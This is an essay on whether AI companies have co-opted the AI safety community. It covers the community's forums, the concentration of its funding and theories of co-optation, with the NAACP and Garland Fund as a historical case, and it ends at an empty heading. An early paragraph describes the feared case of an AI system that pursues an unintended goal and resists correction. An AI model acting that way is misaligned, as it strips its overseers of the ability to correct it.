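# Co-optation of the AI safety community and its forums

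## The AI safety community, its forums and its funders

The AI safety community is a loose network of researchers, organisations, donors and forum members who work on preventing severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence. It formed in the 2000s around a handful of writers, and now has more than a thousand full-time workers and receives several hundred million dollars a year in grants. Many of its members work for the companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and some of its largest donors have invested in those companies. Critics, many of them members, say the companies have co-opted the community, by which they roughly mean that the companies have absorbed its people and language and so weakened its ability to oppose them. Others think the community has influenced the companies more than the companies have influenced it.

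Their central fear is losing control of an AI system that outperforms people at most intellectual work. A company or government might build a system that pursues a goal its builders did not quite intend and that can resist correction by the time anyone notices. The best-known illustration comes from the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in 2003 described a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips and which, without malice, turns everything within reach into paperclips, including people. Many members also worry that people might use AI to build weapons or seize power. They use the term existential risk for the worst outcomes, which are extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future.

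Alignment is the work of making AI systems act according to human values or, in a narrower usage, the intentions of the people who run them. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer, traces the modern field to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000. Universities mostly stayed away from the subject, with exceptions such as the centre that the computer scientist Stuart Russell opened at Berkeley in 2016. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe". People who wanted to work on it had to create their own places to publish and argue.

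### Three forums

Yudkowsky started LessWrong in 2009 as a site for essays on human reasoning and its errors, with AI as a recurring theme. Its regulars often call themselves rationalists. Activity had declined by the mid-2010s, and in 2017 a team led by Oliver Habryka rebuilt the site. That team is now Lightcone Infrastructure, a Berkeley nonprofit that still runs LessWrong. Anyone can open an account and post, though moderators review what newcomers write. Some alignment researchers publish their findings there first, and a few rarely publish anywhere else.

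The AI Alignment Forum, which the same team opened in 2018, is narrower and much harder to join. Anyone can read it, and its posts also appear on LessWrong, where the public can reply. Only members can post directly, and newcomers must first earn "significant trust" from existing members. Transformer notes that a job in alignment research is not enough. The site recommends writing a lot of very good alignment work on LessWrong and waiting for members to notice it.

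The Effective Altruism Forum dates from 2014 and belongs to the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that supports the effective altruism movement. Anyone can register. The site covers AI, global poverty and animal welfare, and the community conducts much of its debate about itself there, including which grants were wise, which employers are acceptable, and who should explain their actions to whom.

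All three sites rank posts partly by karma, the points readers give and take away by voting. Votes from users with a lot of karma count for more.

### Effective altruism and one large fortune

Effective altruists try to do as much good as they can with a given amount of money or time, using evidence and calculation to choose among causes. They first favoured malaria nets and deworming programmes. Later they gave existential risk higher priority, reasoning that even a small reduction in the chance of extinction would be worth a great deal. The movement is still a minor presence in global health, but it dominates AI safety, partly because, as Transformer points out, it arrived early, when hardly anyone else would fund the work.

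Most of the money has come through Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded GiveWell, which evaluates charities, in 2007. In 2011 Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and of the software company Asana, set up a foundation, Good Ventures. GiveWell and Good Ventures began a joint project to look for giving opportunities beyond GiveWell's usual range. This project became Open Philanthropy, which has been independent since June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). It took its current name on 18 November 2025. In a press release, Coefficient Giving (2025) attributed the change to its growing work for other donors and said it had directed more than $4 billion since 2014.

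Coefficient Giving remains tied to its first donors, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Tuna chairs it. The couple's foundation, Good Ventures, has no staff of its own, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, so Coefficient's employees do most of the work of finding and judging grants. The couple have given away over $5 billion, and Coefficient reports that they intend to spend down the vast majority of their wealth in their lifetimes. Coefficient also funds some journalism about the field, including Transformer, which discloses that Coefficient is its primary funder.

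### The companies and the circle they came from

The people who feared advanced AI and the people who set out to build it often knew each other, and in several cases they were the same people.

DeepMind was founded first, in London in 2010. Two of its founders, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, recruited Peter Thiel as an early investor through the Singularity Summit, a conference that Yudkowsky's institute organised. Google bought the company in 2014. According to Transformer, DeepMind could in those years offer people interested in alignment more resources, research time and prestige than a university could.

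OpenAI followed in 2015, as a nonprofit that promised to build AI for everyone's benefit. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, the "doomer" canon, the body of writing that warns of an AI catastrophe, inspired Sam Altman to found the company. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Paul Christiano, who had been active on LessWrong since 2010 and was one of the most influential alignment thinkers of the decade, went to work there. So did Dario Amodei, lead author of an early and widely read paper on practical safety problems, who then led the scaling of the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3. This last part comes from *What just happened?*, an essay by Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher who is now a severe critic of the role that alignment researchers played there.

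Amodei left with a group of colleagues and in 2021 founded Anthropic with his sister Daniela and others. The personal ties to the community were close. Amodei and Christiano had both been technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and for a time shared a house with its co-founder, Karnofsky. Karnofsky later married Daniela Amodei, and he joined Anthropic in January 2025.

Anthropic's early funding came from some of the largest donors to effective altruist causes. Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who has financed work on existential risk for many years, invested in the company's first funding round. About a year later, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, bought some $500 million of non-voting shares. Bankman-Fried's giving ended when FTX collapsed in November 2022. Tallinn has since argued that Anthropic's founders would have raised the money without him.

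How much of this circle remains inside Anthropic is a sensitive question. Daniela Amodei, now the company's president, has said that she does not identify with the term effective altruism and thinks it a little outdated. An employee who does identify with it has described Anthropic, probably accurately, as vastly closer to the movement than almost any other large company but vastly further from it than the movement's own organisations.

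People have also left AI companies for nonprofits and government. Christiano left OpenAI and founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. METR, which tests AI companies' models for dangerous abilities, grew out of it. METR's founder and several of its researchers had worked at AI companies, and others came from Coefficient and similar funding and recruiting groups. Christiano later took a senior safety post at the US government's AI standards centre.

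### How large the field is

A rough count from September 2025 found about 1,100 people working full-time on AI safety, some 600 in technical research and 500 in policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. The same author counted 400 in 2022. Both totals are very uncertain. The count covers people at organisations he could identify as working on AI safety, so it misses academics who do such work under another label, and it probably overcounts staff at some broad policy institutes.

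The count may also be far too low for the companies. It credits Anthropic with 40 technical safety staff, about 6 per cent of its technical total. *Have we already lost?* (2026), an essay on LessWrong, claims that Anthropic now employs a clear majority of the field's talent, weighted by skill. This is one author's impression and isn't based on a tally. Both can be right only if the count misses most of Anthropic's safety staff or the essay gives enormous weight to a few dozen people, though a year of hiring may explain part of the gap.

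Money is easier to track. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which a small grant-making platform keeps up to date for people seeking funds, lists what the main philanthropic funders gave in 2025 and what it expects of them in 2026. Its figures as of 1 November 2026, with the smallest funders added together:

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
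| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Lightcone Commons | none | $45 million |
| Six smaller funders | about $32 million | about $93 million |

The 2025 column adds up to roughly $566 million, of which Coefficient's share is 72 per cent. This slightly overstates its share, because $85 million of its figure comes from a fund for global catastrophic risks in general. Without that fund, the share is about 67 per cent. Some money is also counted twice, where one funder gives through another. The table leaves out governments, which have become large funders since 2023, and AI companies' spending on their own safety teams. Coefficient therefore provided roughly two-thirds to three-quarters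 of the philanthropy in 2025, but may not have provided most of the field's money.

Coefficient Giving is also growing fast. Its commitments to technical safety, security and training new people rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, according to its article *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*.

The figures in the 2026 column are much less certain, because Coefficient's billion covers pandemics as well as AI, and several other entries are targets or upper limits. Taken at face value, they would reduce Coefficient's share to about 54 per cent and put a newcomer, the OpenAI Foundation, in second place. The foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, said in June 2026 that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for what it calls AI resilience, but by November it had not published a list of them.

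A single donor can also fund more of the field than any one row shows. For years Tallinn was the only funder of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, but Moskovitz joined him in 2026 and is paying $29 million of the $63 million recommended in its main round. Both men also fund Lightcone Commons.

### Why reputation counts for so much

No one can estimate how many deaths a paper on alignment prevents per dollar, the way donors can for malaria nets. Researchers want to know whether a method will hold in systems more capable than any in use, and tests on today's models can only partly show this. If no catastrophe occurs, it will be hard to tell whose work prevented it, or whether one was ever going to happen.

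Other sciences whose benefits are far off rely on peer review in the meantime. AI safety has largely gone without it, mainly for the sake of speed. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the research group Apollo, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, and that three months at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere. The field relies instead on the informal opinions colleagues form on the forums, on social media and in shared offices in Berkeley, San Francisco and London.

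That opinion affects who gets hired. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had recently vetted applicants for his team, told Transformer that it is "just so much easier" to take on someone he already knows than a stranger from the internet. Much of the funding also depends on being known. Coefficient and Macroscopic find most of their grantees through their own research, and Astralis accepts no unsolicited requests, so a researcher whom nobody at these funders has heard of is at a large disadvantage. Some smaller funders do run open applications, including BlueDot Impact, which has made more than 1,200 grants, many of them tiny. Some prominent forum members also help decide grants. Habryka, whose nonprofit runs LessWrong, also launched Lightcone Commons, and its evaluators include Yudkowsky and several of LessWrong's best-known writers.

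People in the field suspect that belief also follows status, though belief is harder to trace than money. The usual example is mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what a model is computing by examining its internal parts and which drew many young researchers in the mid-2020s. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the enthusiasm "misguided" and attributed it to "the sentiments of Anthropic leadership and associated grantmakers". He may be wrong about interpretability, but no experiment is likely to settle the matter soon, so a student choosing a research topic this year has to rely mostly on what respected people think of it.

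## What co-optation is and what it is not

In the ordinary sense of the word, a committee co-opts a member by choosing one itself, without an election, which need not harm anyone. Critics of the AI companies use the word in a less innocent sense, which comes from the American sociologist Philip Selznick. He noticed that an organisation can let in people who threaten it as a way of dealing with them.

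### Selznick and the Tennessee Valley

Philip Selznick defined co-optation as the process of absorbing new elements into an organisation's leadership or policy-making structure "as a means of averting threats to its stability or existence" (quoted in Betz's 1964 thesis, *Philip Selznick*). He developed the definition in *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), a study of the Tennessee Valley Authority. Congress had created this federal agency in 1933 to build dams, control floods, generate electricity and improve farming in a poor part of the American South. The agency was new to the region, where farming interests were well organised, and it promised to work through local institutions rather than bypass them.

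Selznick found two quite different practices under that promise. In formal co-optation, as he called it, an organisation gives outsiders seats, titles or committees, and so shares responsibility for its decisions, but keeps the power to make them. In the TVA's local farmers' associations, for example, members helped run trials of the agency's fertiliser, while the county agents, who were professional farm advisers, stayed largely in charge.

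Informal co-optation is a concession to someone who can already harm the organisation. The outsiders get a real say in policy, usually without any announcement, because announcing it would make people ask who was running the organisation. The TVA handed most of its farm programme to the state universities' agricultural colleges and their advisory services. The colleges had an ally on its board. Harcourt Morgan, the director mainly responsible for agriculture, was president of the University of Tennessee and had been its dean of agriculture, according to Invention & Technology's *Crisis Behind The TVA*. The colleges were also close to the American Farm Bureau Federation, a lobby in which better-off farmers had the most influence.

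The TVA gained political protection from this and survived, but Selznick thought it gave up a lot in return. Its agricultural staff sided with the colleges against other federal agencies that were trying to conserve soil and help poor farmers. The TVA also dropped a plan to keep wide strips of land around its reservoirs publicly owned, which let private owners profit from the new shoreline. If Selznick was right, bringing in outsiders changed the agency at least as much as it softened their opposition.

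Betz describes the same process almost admiringly, as a way to keep an organisation stable and channel local feeling into a region's democratic development. *Power Plays*, a later reanalysis of the agency's early years that also re-examines Selznick's book, instead explains those years through conflicts within the New Deal, the politics of policy networks and "ruthless domination". The disagreement matters for the definition because co-optation involves letting people in, and an agency that simply defeats people has not done that.

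Later definitions do not specify a single result. The wording of the *cooptation* entry in Loterre, a French database of scientific terms, is taken from the *Encyclopedia of Governance*. Under this definition, bringing adversaries into an organisation can be symbolic, with no significant effect on what the organisation does, or it can end in "goal displacement", where a group's resources go to purposes other than the original ones.

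### Gamson's grid

Selznick wrote mainly about the organisation that does the absorbing, while William Gamson, another American sociologist, wrote about the challengers. For *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975), Gamson studied 53 American groups active between 1800 and 1945, many of them trade unions, and tried to work out why some succeeded.

He counted two kinds of success, and Giugni (1994), in *The outcomes of social movements*, quotes his definitions of both. A group wins acceptance when its antagonists treat it as "a valid spokesman for a legitimate set of interests". It wins new advantages when the people it acts for gain something "during the challenge and its aftermath". Crossing the two gives four outcomes:

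| | New advantages | No new advantages |
|---|---|---|
| **Acceptance** | Full response | Co-optation |
| **No acceptance** | Pre-emption | Collapse |

In this grid, a group is co-opted when it gets a hearing but wins nothing for its cause. Pre-emption is the reverse. For example, a government might refuse to meet a union federation and then pass the law that the federation wanted. Most of Gamson's groups won both a hearing and gains for their cause, or neither, and only about one in ten were co-opted.

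That fraction is weak evidence because it rests on a handful of groups, none of them later than 1945. Giugni also points out that Gamson made little use of the four-way grid in his own analysis, which mostly treats acceptance and new advantages as separate results. So the book defines co-optation clearly but explains little about what causes it.

Gamson found that groups that used disruptive tactics did better on both of his measures of success. If that holds, a group that gives up disruption in order to be taken seriously may be giving up a tactic that works. But *Was It Worth the Effort?* (Giugni 1998) reports conflicting evidence. Violent strikes did better than peaceful ones in France, but worse in Italy between 1878 and 1903. The sociologist Jack Goldstone reanalysed Gamson's data and concluded that neither tactics nor organisation affected success, and that what mattered was whether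 the country was in a general crisis.

Two other reanalyses of the same data found that groups did better when they were not trying to displace their opponents. This makes co-optation harder to identify, because the groups that powerful people accept are disproportionately ones that never threatened them much. An outsider who sees a mild, well-connected organisation can't tell from its mildness whether being accepted made it mild or it was accepted because it was already mild.

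### Where the two definitions part

Selznick and Gamson disagree about Selznick's best-known example. The farm interests in the Tennessee Valley won both acceptance from the TVA and policies they wanted. In Gamson's grid, that is a full response, the best possible outcome. Selznick considered it co-optation because he was looking at how the agency dealt with a threat, regardless of whether the people it let in benefited.

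Whether a group looks co-opted also depends on when its advantages are counted. The sociologists Frances Fox Piven and Richard Cloward argued, in work that Giugni summarises, that governments make concessions when poor people riot or strike but usually take them back once things are quiet. A group's outcome could look like a full response in one year and like co-optation five years later, with no change in how anyone behaved towards the group.

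For these reasons, it is better to define co-optation without reference to what the group gets in return. A co-opted group loses some of its ability to oppose, whether it gets a lot or a little. Whether the exchange was worthwhile is a separate question.

Selznick's definition also has to be widened in one respect to fit the AI safety community. Few of the community's members are in the leadership of any AI company, and a web forum can't join a board. But a company can hire the people who would have criticised it, gain influence over the places where they argue, or take over their vocabulary. Co-optation in this wider sense means absorbing a challenger's people, platforms or language in a way that reduces the challenger's capacity to oppose the absorber. A company that hires a hundred safety researchers has therefore co-opted the community only if the hiring reduces the community's capacity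 to oppose it.

### Neighbouring ideas

Regulatory capture is the concept closest to co-optation, and writers on AI often use the two terms interchangeably. In the standard account, which the economist George Stigler gave in 1971, industries want things that only a state can provide, such as subsidies, barriers to new competitors and control over prices, and they give politicians votes and money in return. Stigler therefore expected that a regulated industry had usually obtained the regulation itself, and that the rules mainly benefited it.

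A regulator in Stigler's theory need never have been the industry's opponent, and the industry may have wanted it from the start. Its legal powers make it worth capturing. The AI safety community has no such powers, but it has expertise, a reputation for caring about the danger, and some ability to embarrass people. The term "capture" is better kept for an end state in which a body that should judge an interest can no longer act against it. Co-optation can lead to capture, but it can also stop well short of it. A movement that has lost a third of its best critics to the companies is weaker, but it may still be able to attack them. The two ideas are closest for groups such as METR, which have no legal authority over the companies whose models they test but which outsiders rely on to judge those models.

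Persuasion changes what people think by giving them reasons. Someone who no longer favours a halt to AI development may simply have heard a better argument. This is the innocent explanation that companies and their employees most often give, and it is sometimes true.

In an alliance, each side keeps its own leaders, money and members, and can leave. An AI company and a safety nonprofit that lobby for the same bill are allies as long as the nonprofit could oppose the company on the next one. An alliance can turn into co-optation, typically when one partner comes to depend on the other for its budget or access.

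Coercion works without changing people's minds. A company that threatens to sue a critic may silence her, but she still holds her opinion and will probably voice it once the threat has gone. A critic who has been co-opted may no longer hold that opinion.

The last neighbouring process needs no outsider. The German-born sociologist Robert Michels, whose writings Betz lists among Selznick's sources, argued in 1911 that even democratic parties end up under the rule of a few leaders. He called this the iron law of oligarchy, and his main example was the German Social Democratic Party, which was socialist and in principle deeply democratic. A large party needs full-time officials, who gain skills, contacts and control of the party's newspapers that ordinary members can't match. The officials also have salaries and positions to protect, so they become wary of anything that might destroy the organisation,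 including revolution.

Much of what people attribute to the AI companies could be Michels's process. Groups that began as a few friends with a website now have payrolls, offices and government contacts, and they would probably have grown more cautious even if OpenAI and Anthropic had never hired anyone. To separate the two causes, one could compare groups of similar age and size with and without company ties.

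Michels's law is open to dispute. Piven and Cloward made the related argument that movements succeed to the extent that they avoid building strong organisations. But in Gamson's data, the more bureaucratic and centralised groups did better. Both could be right if organisation helps a group win what it asks for but slowly leads it to ask for less.

### Two tests

Suppose a group has a tie to a company, such as a grant, and agrees with the company on most things. There are two rival ways to decide whether the tie is a problem.

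The counterfactual test is whether the group would say something else if it had never had the tie. If a nonprofit stopped calling for a moratorium after taking a company's money but would have continued without it, the money changed its position. If it would have stopped anyway, it wasn't co-opted. This test is close to what most people mean by influence, and it doesn't count honest agreement with a funder as co-optation.

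Nobody can observe what the group would have said without the tie. Comparing it with similar groups that lack the tie may mislead, because people who already sympathise with a company are more likely to apply for its grants and jobs, so the groups probably differed to begin with. The test also fails when a tie gives people knowledge. A researcher who joins an AI company and sees how its safety work is done may come to trust it more, for good reasons. She would have said something else had she stayed outside, because she would have known less. Taken literally, the test would wrongly class her as co-opted.

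In 2026, a member of the community proposed a stricter standard while writing about the donations that Anthropic's employees were about to make. Under this standard, the problem begins when a funding relationship makes the recipient less able to produce findings that threaten the funder, whether or not the recipient has any such findings now. The writer compared this to a drug company funding the institute that evaluates its drugs. The drugs may be good and the researchers honest, but the institute is still less able to report that a drug doesn't work, and it exists to be able to do that when necessary.

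This capacity test is practical because one can apply it before anything has gone wrong and without guessing what people privately believe. One can check how much of the budget comes from the funder, how long the reserves would last, whether the contract lets the funder veto publication, and whether anyone else would pay for the work.

However, capacity comes in degrees, and the test sets no threshold. Nearly every organisation depends on somebody, so under a strict reading a university department with one large grant would fail along with a lobby group that lives on company money. The test also doesn't measure courage. A group with three weeks of reserves may publish and then have to close, while friendship may keep a group quiet even if it has reserves for three years.

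The same writer also argued that if a community says it doesn't need to threaten its most powerful members' interests because those members are aligned with good outcomes, it is giving the answer a captured system would give. That is true, but an uncaptured community with trustworthy members might give the same answer. The answer is a reason to check the budgets and contracts, but it isn't evidence by itself.

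### Three invented cases

Suppose an AI company hires a researcher who has said for years that its testing is inadequate, and two years later she is still saying so in public. She passes the counterfactual test, since the job hasn't changed what she says. Her capacity to criticize the company is less clear. She may be free to repeat her well-known criticisms but not to publish the worst thing she has learned at work. If her contract forbids that, or if she would lose shares worth several years' pay, she has lost the capacity that matters most.

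Neither test, applied to her alone, detects her effect on the company's reputation. The company can point to her as proof that it welcomes dissent while ignoring everything she recommends. This closely resembles Selznick's formal co-optation, and it can happen to someone who never softens what she says. The harm is that her audience may worry less about the company because she works there.

Suppose a foundation whose money comes from shares in an AI company funds a think tank. Both believe that careful companies should keep building advanced AI, and the think tank believed this before it had heard of the foundation. The think tank therefore passes the counterfactual test. But it may badly fail the capacity test if the foundation pays 80 per cent of its budget, because it could not meet its payroll if it changed its mind next year and lost that money.

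The counterfactual test gives a different answer when applied to the whole field. Say that ten think tanks disagree about whether to stop building, and the foundation funds the four it agrees with. Those four hire, publish and brief politicians, while two of the others close. No one has changed their mind or said anything they wouldn't have said without the foundation, but the field now sounds much friendlier to the companies than it otherwise would have. This is a selection effect, a change in a group's make-up because some members grow or leave. The political scientist Megan Ming Francis uses the term movement capture for cases in which funders use their leverage to redirect a movement's agenda. Critics can therefore be right that money changed the debate even when an organisation is right that nobody bought it.

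In the third case, most members of a forum think that nobody who worries about AI should work for an AI company. Then someone posts a long and careful argument for doing so, members spend weeks attacking it, and most of them end up convinced. If the author has no connection to any company, this is persuasion by both tests. The same should hold if the author works for one, provided the argument would have convinced the same readers had a stranger posted it. The forum keeps its capacity as long as a member can argue the opposite the following month and get a fair reading.

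In real forums, readers can't easily tell how much of their reaction is due to the argument and how much to the author's standing. If their friends, colleagues and likely future employers all lean one way, moving that way will feel like learning, and it may well be learning. A company can also pay people who have time to write long posts, so its side may be better argued without being more correct. A critic who calls this co-optation should be able to name something the forum has lost, such as criticisms that moderators no longer allow or good critics who have stopped posting. It isn't enough that most members now disagree with the critic.

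The tests work better together. The counterfactual to consider is whether the group or field would be better able to oppose the company if the tie had never existed, rather than whether its opinions would be different. By that standard, a researcher who learned something inside a company and can still publish against it has lost nothing, while a field that lost two of its ten think tanks is less able to oppose the company, even if the other eight are entirely sincere.

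A group that a company's shareholders have funded from its first day is an awkward case, but its fault is a conflict of interest rather than co-optation. The group wouldn't exist without their money, so the money can't have reduced its capacity, and it was never a challenger for anyone to absorb. A conflict of interest is a stake that could bias the group's judgement, whether or not it does. If the public mistakes the group for an independent judge, that may do as much harm as co-optation would.

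### Whether anyone has to mean it

Selznick's wording suggests that co-optation is intentional, since an organisation that absorbs people "as a means of" averting a threat presumably knows about the threat. But his account of the TVA draws on his teacher Robert Merton's work on unanticipated consequences, as Betz notes, and the case fits that pattern. The agency's leaders wanted local support, and there is little reason to think that they set out to weaken their own land policy to get it. Gamson's grid leaves out motive, because it records only what a group ended up with.

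The best argument for requiring intent is that co-optation is an accusation, and people deserve to know what they are accused of. AI companies hire safety researchers because they need the work done. Outsiders who describe this hiring as an operation against a company's critics, without evidence such as a memo or a witness, claim knowledge of the company's motives that they don't have.

But co-optation doesn't require intent, although blaming someone for it generally does. The loss to the opposition is the same whatever the motive was. If most of the people able to check a company's claims now work there, outsiders are less able to check them, even if every hire was well meant. Requiring proof of intent would also exclude most of what worries the community's own critics, who tend to describe many decent people making separate decisions about jobs, grants and research topics.

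Some members dislike this way of talking because it can let people off too easily. If nobody intended the result and everyone was following incentives, nobody seems to have to do anything about it. One of them, replying to the 2026 argument about capacity, called being trapped by incentives an extremely lame excuse and said Anthropic was making an active and unforced decision. The objection has some force even for those who think better of the company. An employer may not have meant to silence anyone when it hired its critics, but once it knows that a rule stops them from publishing what they find, it is deciding to keep that rule.

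## How funding redirects a movement

The term "movement capture" comes from Francis's *The Price of Civil Rights* (2019), a study of a single grant. It describes how a small left-wing foundation helped turn America's leading Black rights organisation from fighting lynching to fighting segregated schools. The foundation wished the organisation well, and the new campaign ended in one of the most famous court victories in American history, but the surviving letters show the agenda changing almost week by week.

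### The NAACP and the Garland Fund

The National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) was founded in 1909, and for two decades its leaders thought mob violence was the most urgent problem facing Black Americans. They began a national campaign against lynching in 1916 and got an anti-lynching bill through the House of Representatives, but it died in the Senate. In 1923 they won *Moore v. Dempsey*, in which the Supreme Court ruled that a trial dominated by a mob isn't fair. Francis went through the minutes of the NAACP's board from 1911 to 1940 and counted how often it discussed each issue. Violence came first every year until 1931, after which discussion of education rose sharply.

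She attributes the change to the American Fund for Public Service, usually called the Garland Fund. Charles Garland had refused a million-dollar inheritance in 1919 because he objected to the economic system that produced it. He took the money only when the activist Roger Baldwin persuaded him to give it away. The fund opened in 1922. Garland told its directors not to control the policy of any recipient by setting conditions "or by any other means". Following this instruction, they gave the NAACP $2,500 in October 1922 and another $865.50 the following January to publicise the anti-lynching bill.

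The NAACP also had one of its leaders, James Weldon Johnson, on the fund's board, where he was the only Black member. In 1924 he gave his fellow directors five suggestions for helping Black Americans. He put the campaign against lynching first, a legal fund for cases like *Moore* second, and a study of unequal school funding last. Most of the other directors cared more about organised labour and education.

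By May 1929 the money was running down, and Morris Ernst, the treasurer, complained that the directors had no clear idea of their purpose. The board stopped taking applications and decided to consider only projects sponsored by its own members or committees. Francis sees this as the turning point, because the people who would do the work no longer proposed it. That October a committee of Johnson, Ernst and Lewis Gannett recommended giving the NAACP about $300,000 for a campaign on schools, voting, railways and juries. The smallest item in the budget was $10,000 for work against lynching.

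The committee then had to cut the plan to $100,000, and it asked Walter White of the NAACP for cost estimates. White was slow to provide them, and on 8 March 1930 Ernst wrote to him that the delay "is prejudicing us considerably". White asked Johnson what to do, and Johnson replied that Ernst might have something in mind that he hadn't yet set out. On 13 March White wrote to Ernst that if he would say specifically what he wanted, "I will give you what you want." White sent a draft two weeks later, saying that he had followed Ernst's suggestions and had "no pride of authorship".

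The final plan went to the board in May with a request for $100,000 for lawsuits over schools, segregated railway cars, juries and housing. Fighting violence was no longer one of its aims, although the committee cited *Moore* as proof that the NAACP could win. The directors approved the plan six to five. A joint committee of three members from the fund and two from the NAACP oversaw the grant.

Then the Depression destroyed much of the fund's wealth, and it couldn't keep its promise. In 1933 the directors approved just $10,000, with perhaps $10,000 more to follow. Charles Hamilton Houston, who became the NAACP's full-time lawyer in 1934, decided that this would not pay for two national campaigns and chose education. Twenty years later, in *Brown v. Board of Education*, the Supreme Court ruled segregated public schools unconstitutional.

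The letters are good evidence that Ernst shaped the plan and that White resented it, but weaker evidence about how the NAACP ended up with schools alone, since Houston worked for the NAACP and a shortage of money forced his choice. Lynchings had also become rarer, falling from more than 50 in 1922 to about 10 in 1929 by the Tuskegee Institute's count, so the NAACP's leaders might eventually have turned to other issues without Ernst.

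Francis also discusses a rival reading, which she calls organisational maintenance, in which the NAACP changed issues strategically because it needed money to survive. She grants this some merit, but thinks it hides how unequal the NAACP and the Garland Fund were. Before the Garland Fund, no foundation had supported the NAACP, and no individual had given it as much as $1,000. The two readings differ less than they seem to, because in both, the NAACP would probably have kept the fight against lynching as its top priority for longer if someone had offered it $100,000 to do so.

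*Brown* was a good result, and Francis accepts that it would never have happened without the fund's money. Ernst may have seen an opening that the NAACP's leaders had missed. But that doesn't show that they chose to pursue it. Pursuing it reduced their campaign against violence to lobbying Congress, which didn't make lynching a federal hate crime until 2022, and nobody knows what they could have won with ten more cases like *Moore*.

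The NAACP lost some control over its agenda to the Garland Fund, but the fund was not its opponent and the NAACP didn't lose any ability to fight segregation, so this was movement capture without co-optation. Capture and co-optation are more likely to occur together in AI safety, where some donors own shares in the companies the movement is supposed to watch.

*Channeling Black Insurgency* (1986), an earlier study of the same movement, reached a less dramatic conclusion. The sociologists Craig Jenkins and Craig Eckert found that foundations mostly responded to Black protest rather than starting it, and that their money channelled the movement into professional organisations. This can happen without someone like Ernst, because foundations find it easier to give to a group with an office, accounts and a lawyer than to a crowd of volunteers, and the groups they fund grow.

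### Conditions, anticipation and selection

Together, these studies suggest that money can redirect a movement in three ways. The most visible is an explicit condition, such as the Garland Fund's joint committee. Someone has to write the condition down, so a grantee can refuse it or show it to a journalist.

A funder's influence is harder to trace when grantees guess what it wants and offer it before anyone asks, as Johnson advised White to do by finding out what was on Ernst's mind. A critic of Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called, described much the same thing in AI safety. He said the foundation would never tell grantees to avoid controversy or awkward allies, but those who failed to take the hint would get less and less money. His own organisation couldn't get the foundation's money, and he admitted that he was partly speculating. Such claims are very hard to check,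 because the best evidence would be reports that grantees decided not to write.

Donors can shift a field through selection alone, without anyone guessing what they want or obeying their instructions. In an invented field, one group of organisations wants AI companies to keep building carefully, another wants them to stop, and each group spends $10 million a year. Donors somewhat prefer the first group, so its budget grows by 40 per cent a year while the other's grows by 10 per cent. After five years the first group spends $10 million × 1.4⁵, or about $53.8 million, and the second spends $10 million × 1.1⁵, or about $16.1 million. Their shares of the field's spending are then 77 and 23 per cent, and after ten years they would be 92 and 8 per cent.

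Nobody in this example has changed their mind or lost a grant. The second group has grown by 61 per cent in five years, and its directors might truthfully say that fundraising is going well. But a politician who meets someone from the field at random has a more than three in four chance of meeting a member of the first group, and may well conclude that the first group's view is what experts think.

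The first group may do better work, and donors are entitled to fund what they agree with, so the arithmetic doesn't show that they did anything wrong. Whether the funding co-opts the field depends on why they prefer that group. If they judged that its work helps more, the field may be getting better. But if they prefer it because they have a stake in a company, the company has weakened its opposition without having to argue with it.

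### One large funder

Coefficient Giving provides most of the philanthropic funding for AI safety, so selection in the field depends heavily on its decisions. It says that it and Good Ventures hold "a concentrated share" of this funding, and it has asked other donors to "correct our blind spots and make new bets". It adds that it has sometimes wished other funders had made different bets from its own.

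More donors won't necessarily mean more opinions about what to fund. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a forum post that makes the case for working at Coefficient, Coefficient's staff say they also advise dozens of other AI safety funders, some of whom have billions to give. A donor who is new to the field and busy with a job has good reason to take this advice, because the staff have more experience with AI safety grants than anyone else. But if most new donors take it, the field will still, in effect, have one grant committee.

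Many of Coefficient's leading grantees try to protect themselves by taking only a minority of their money from any one source. For example, a group that limits Good Ventures to half of its budget and raises $2 million elsewhere can accept at most $2 million from Good Ventures. Such limits are hard on groups with no other donors, which are often the ones with unusual ideas.

A group that avoids a funder can also leave others more dependent on it. METR and the Alignment Research Center have mostly tried to avoid Open Philanthropy's money because of personal ties between the organisations. The same critic says they took up so much of the other available money that everyone else depended on Open Philanthropy even more. He gave no figures, and I would treat his claim as plausible rather than established.

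The field has already lost one large funder almost overnight. Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX launched the Future Fund, a grant programme, in February 2022, and the fund had committed about $160 million by September. When FTX collapsed in November, the fund's staff resigned together and warned grantees that they would probably never receive many of the promised grants. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that charities also had to return money they had already received.

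For most of 2022 the field had two very large funders, and afterwards it had one. Groups that only FTX's Future Fund had liked then had to fit the priorities of Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) or shrink, though no donor intended this. *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses FTX as a warning about any dominant funder and argues that several clever people diversify better in separate organisations than in one office.

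### The groups that want a pause

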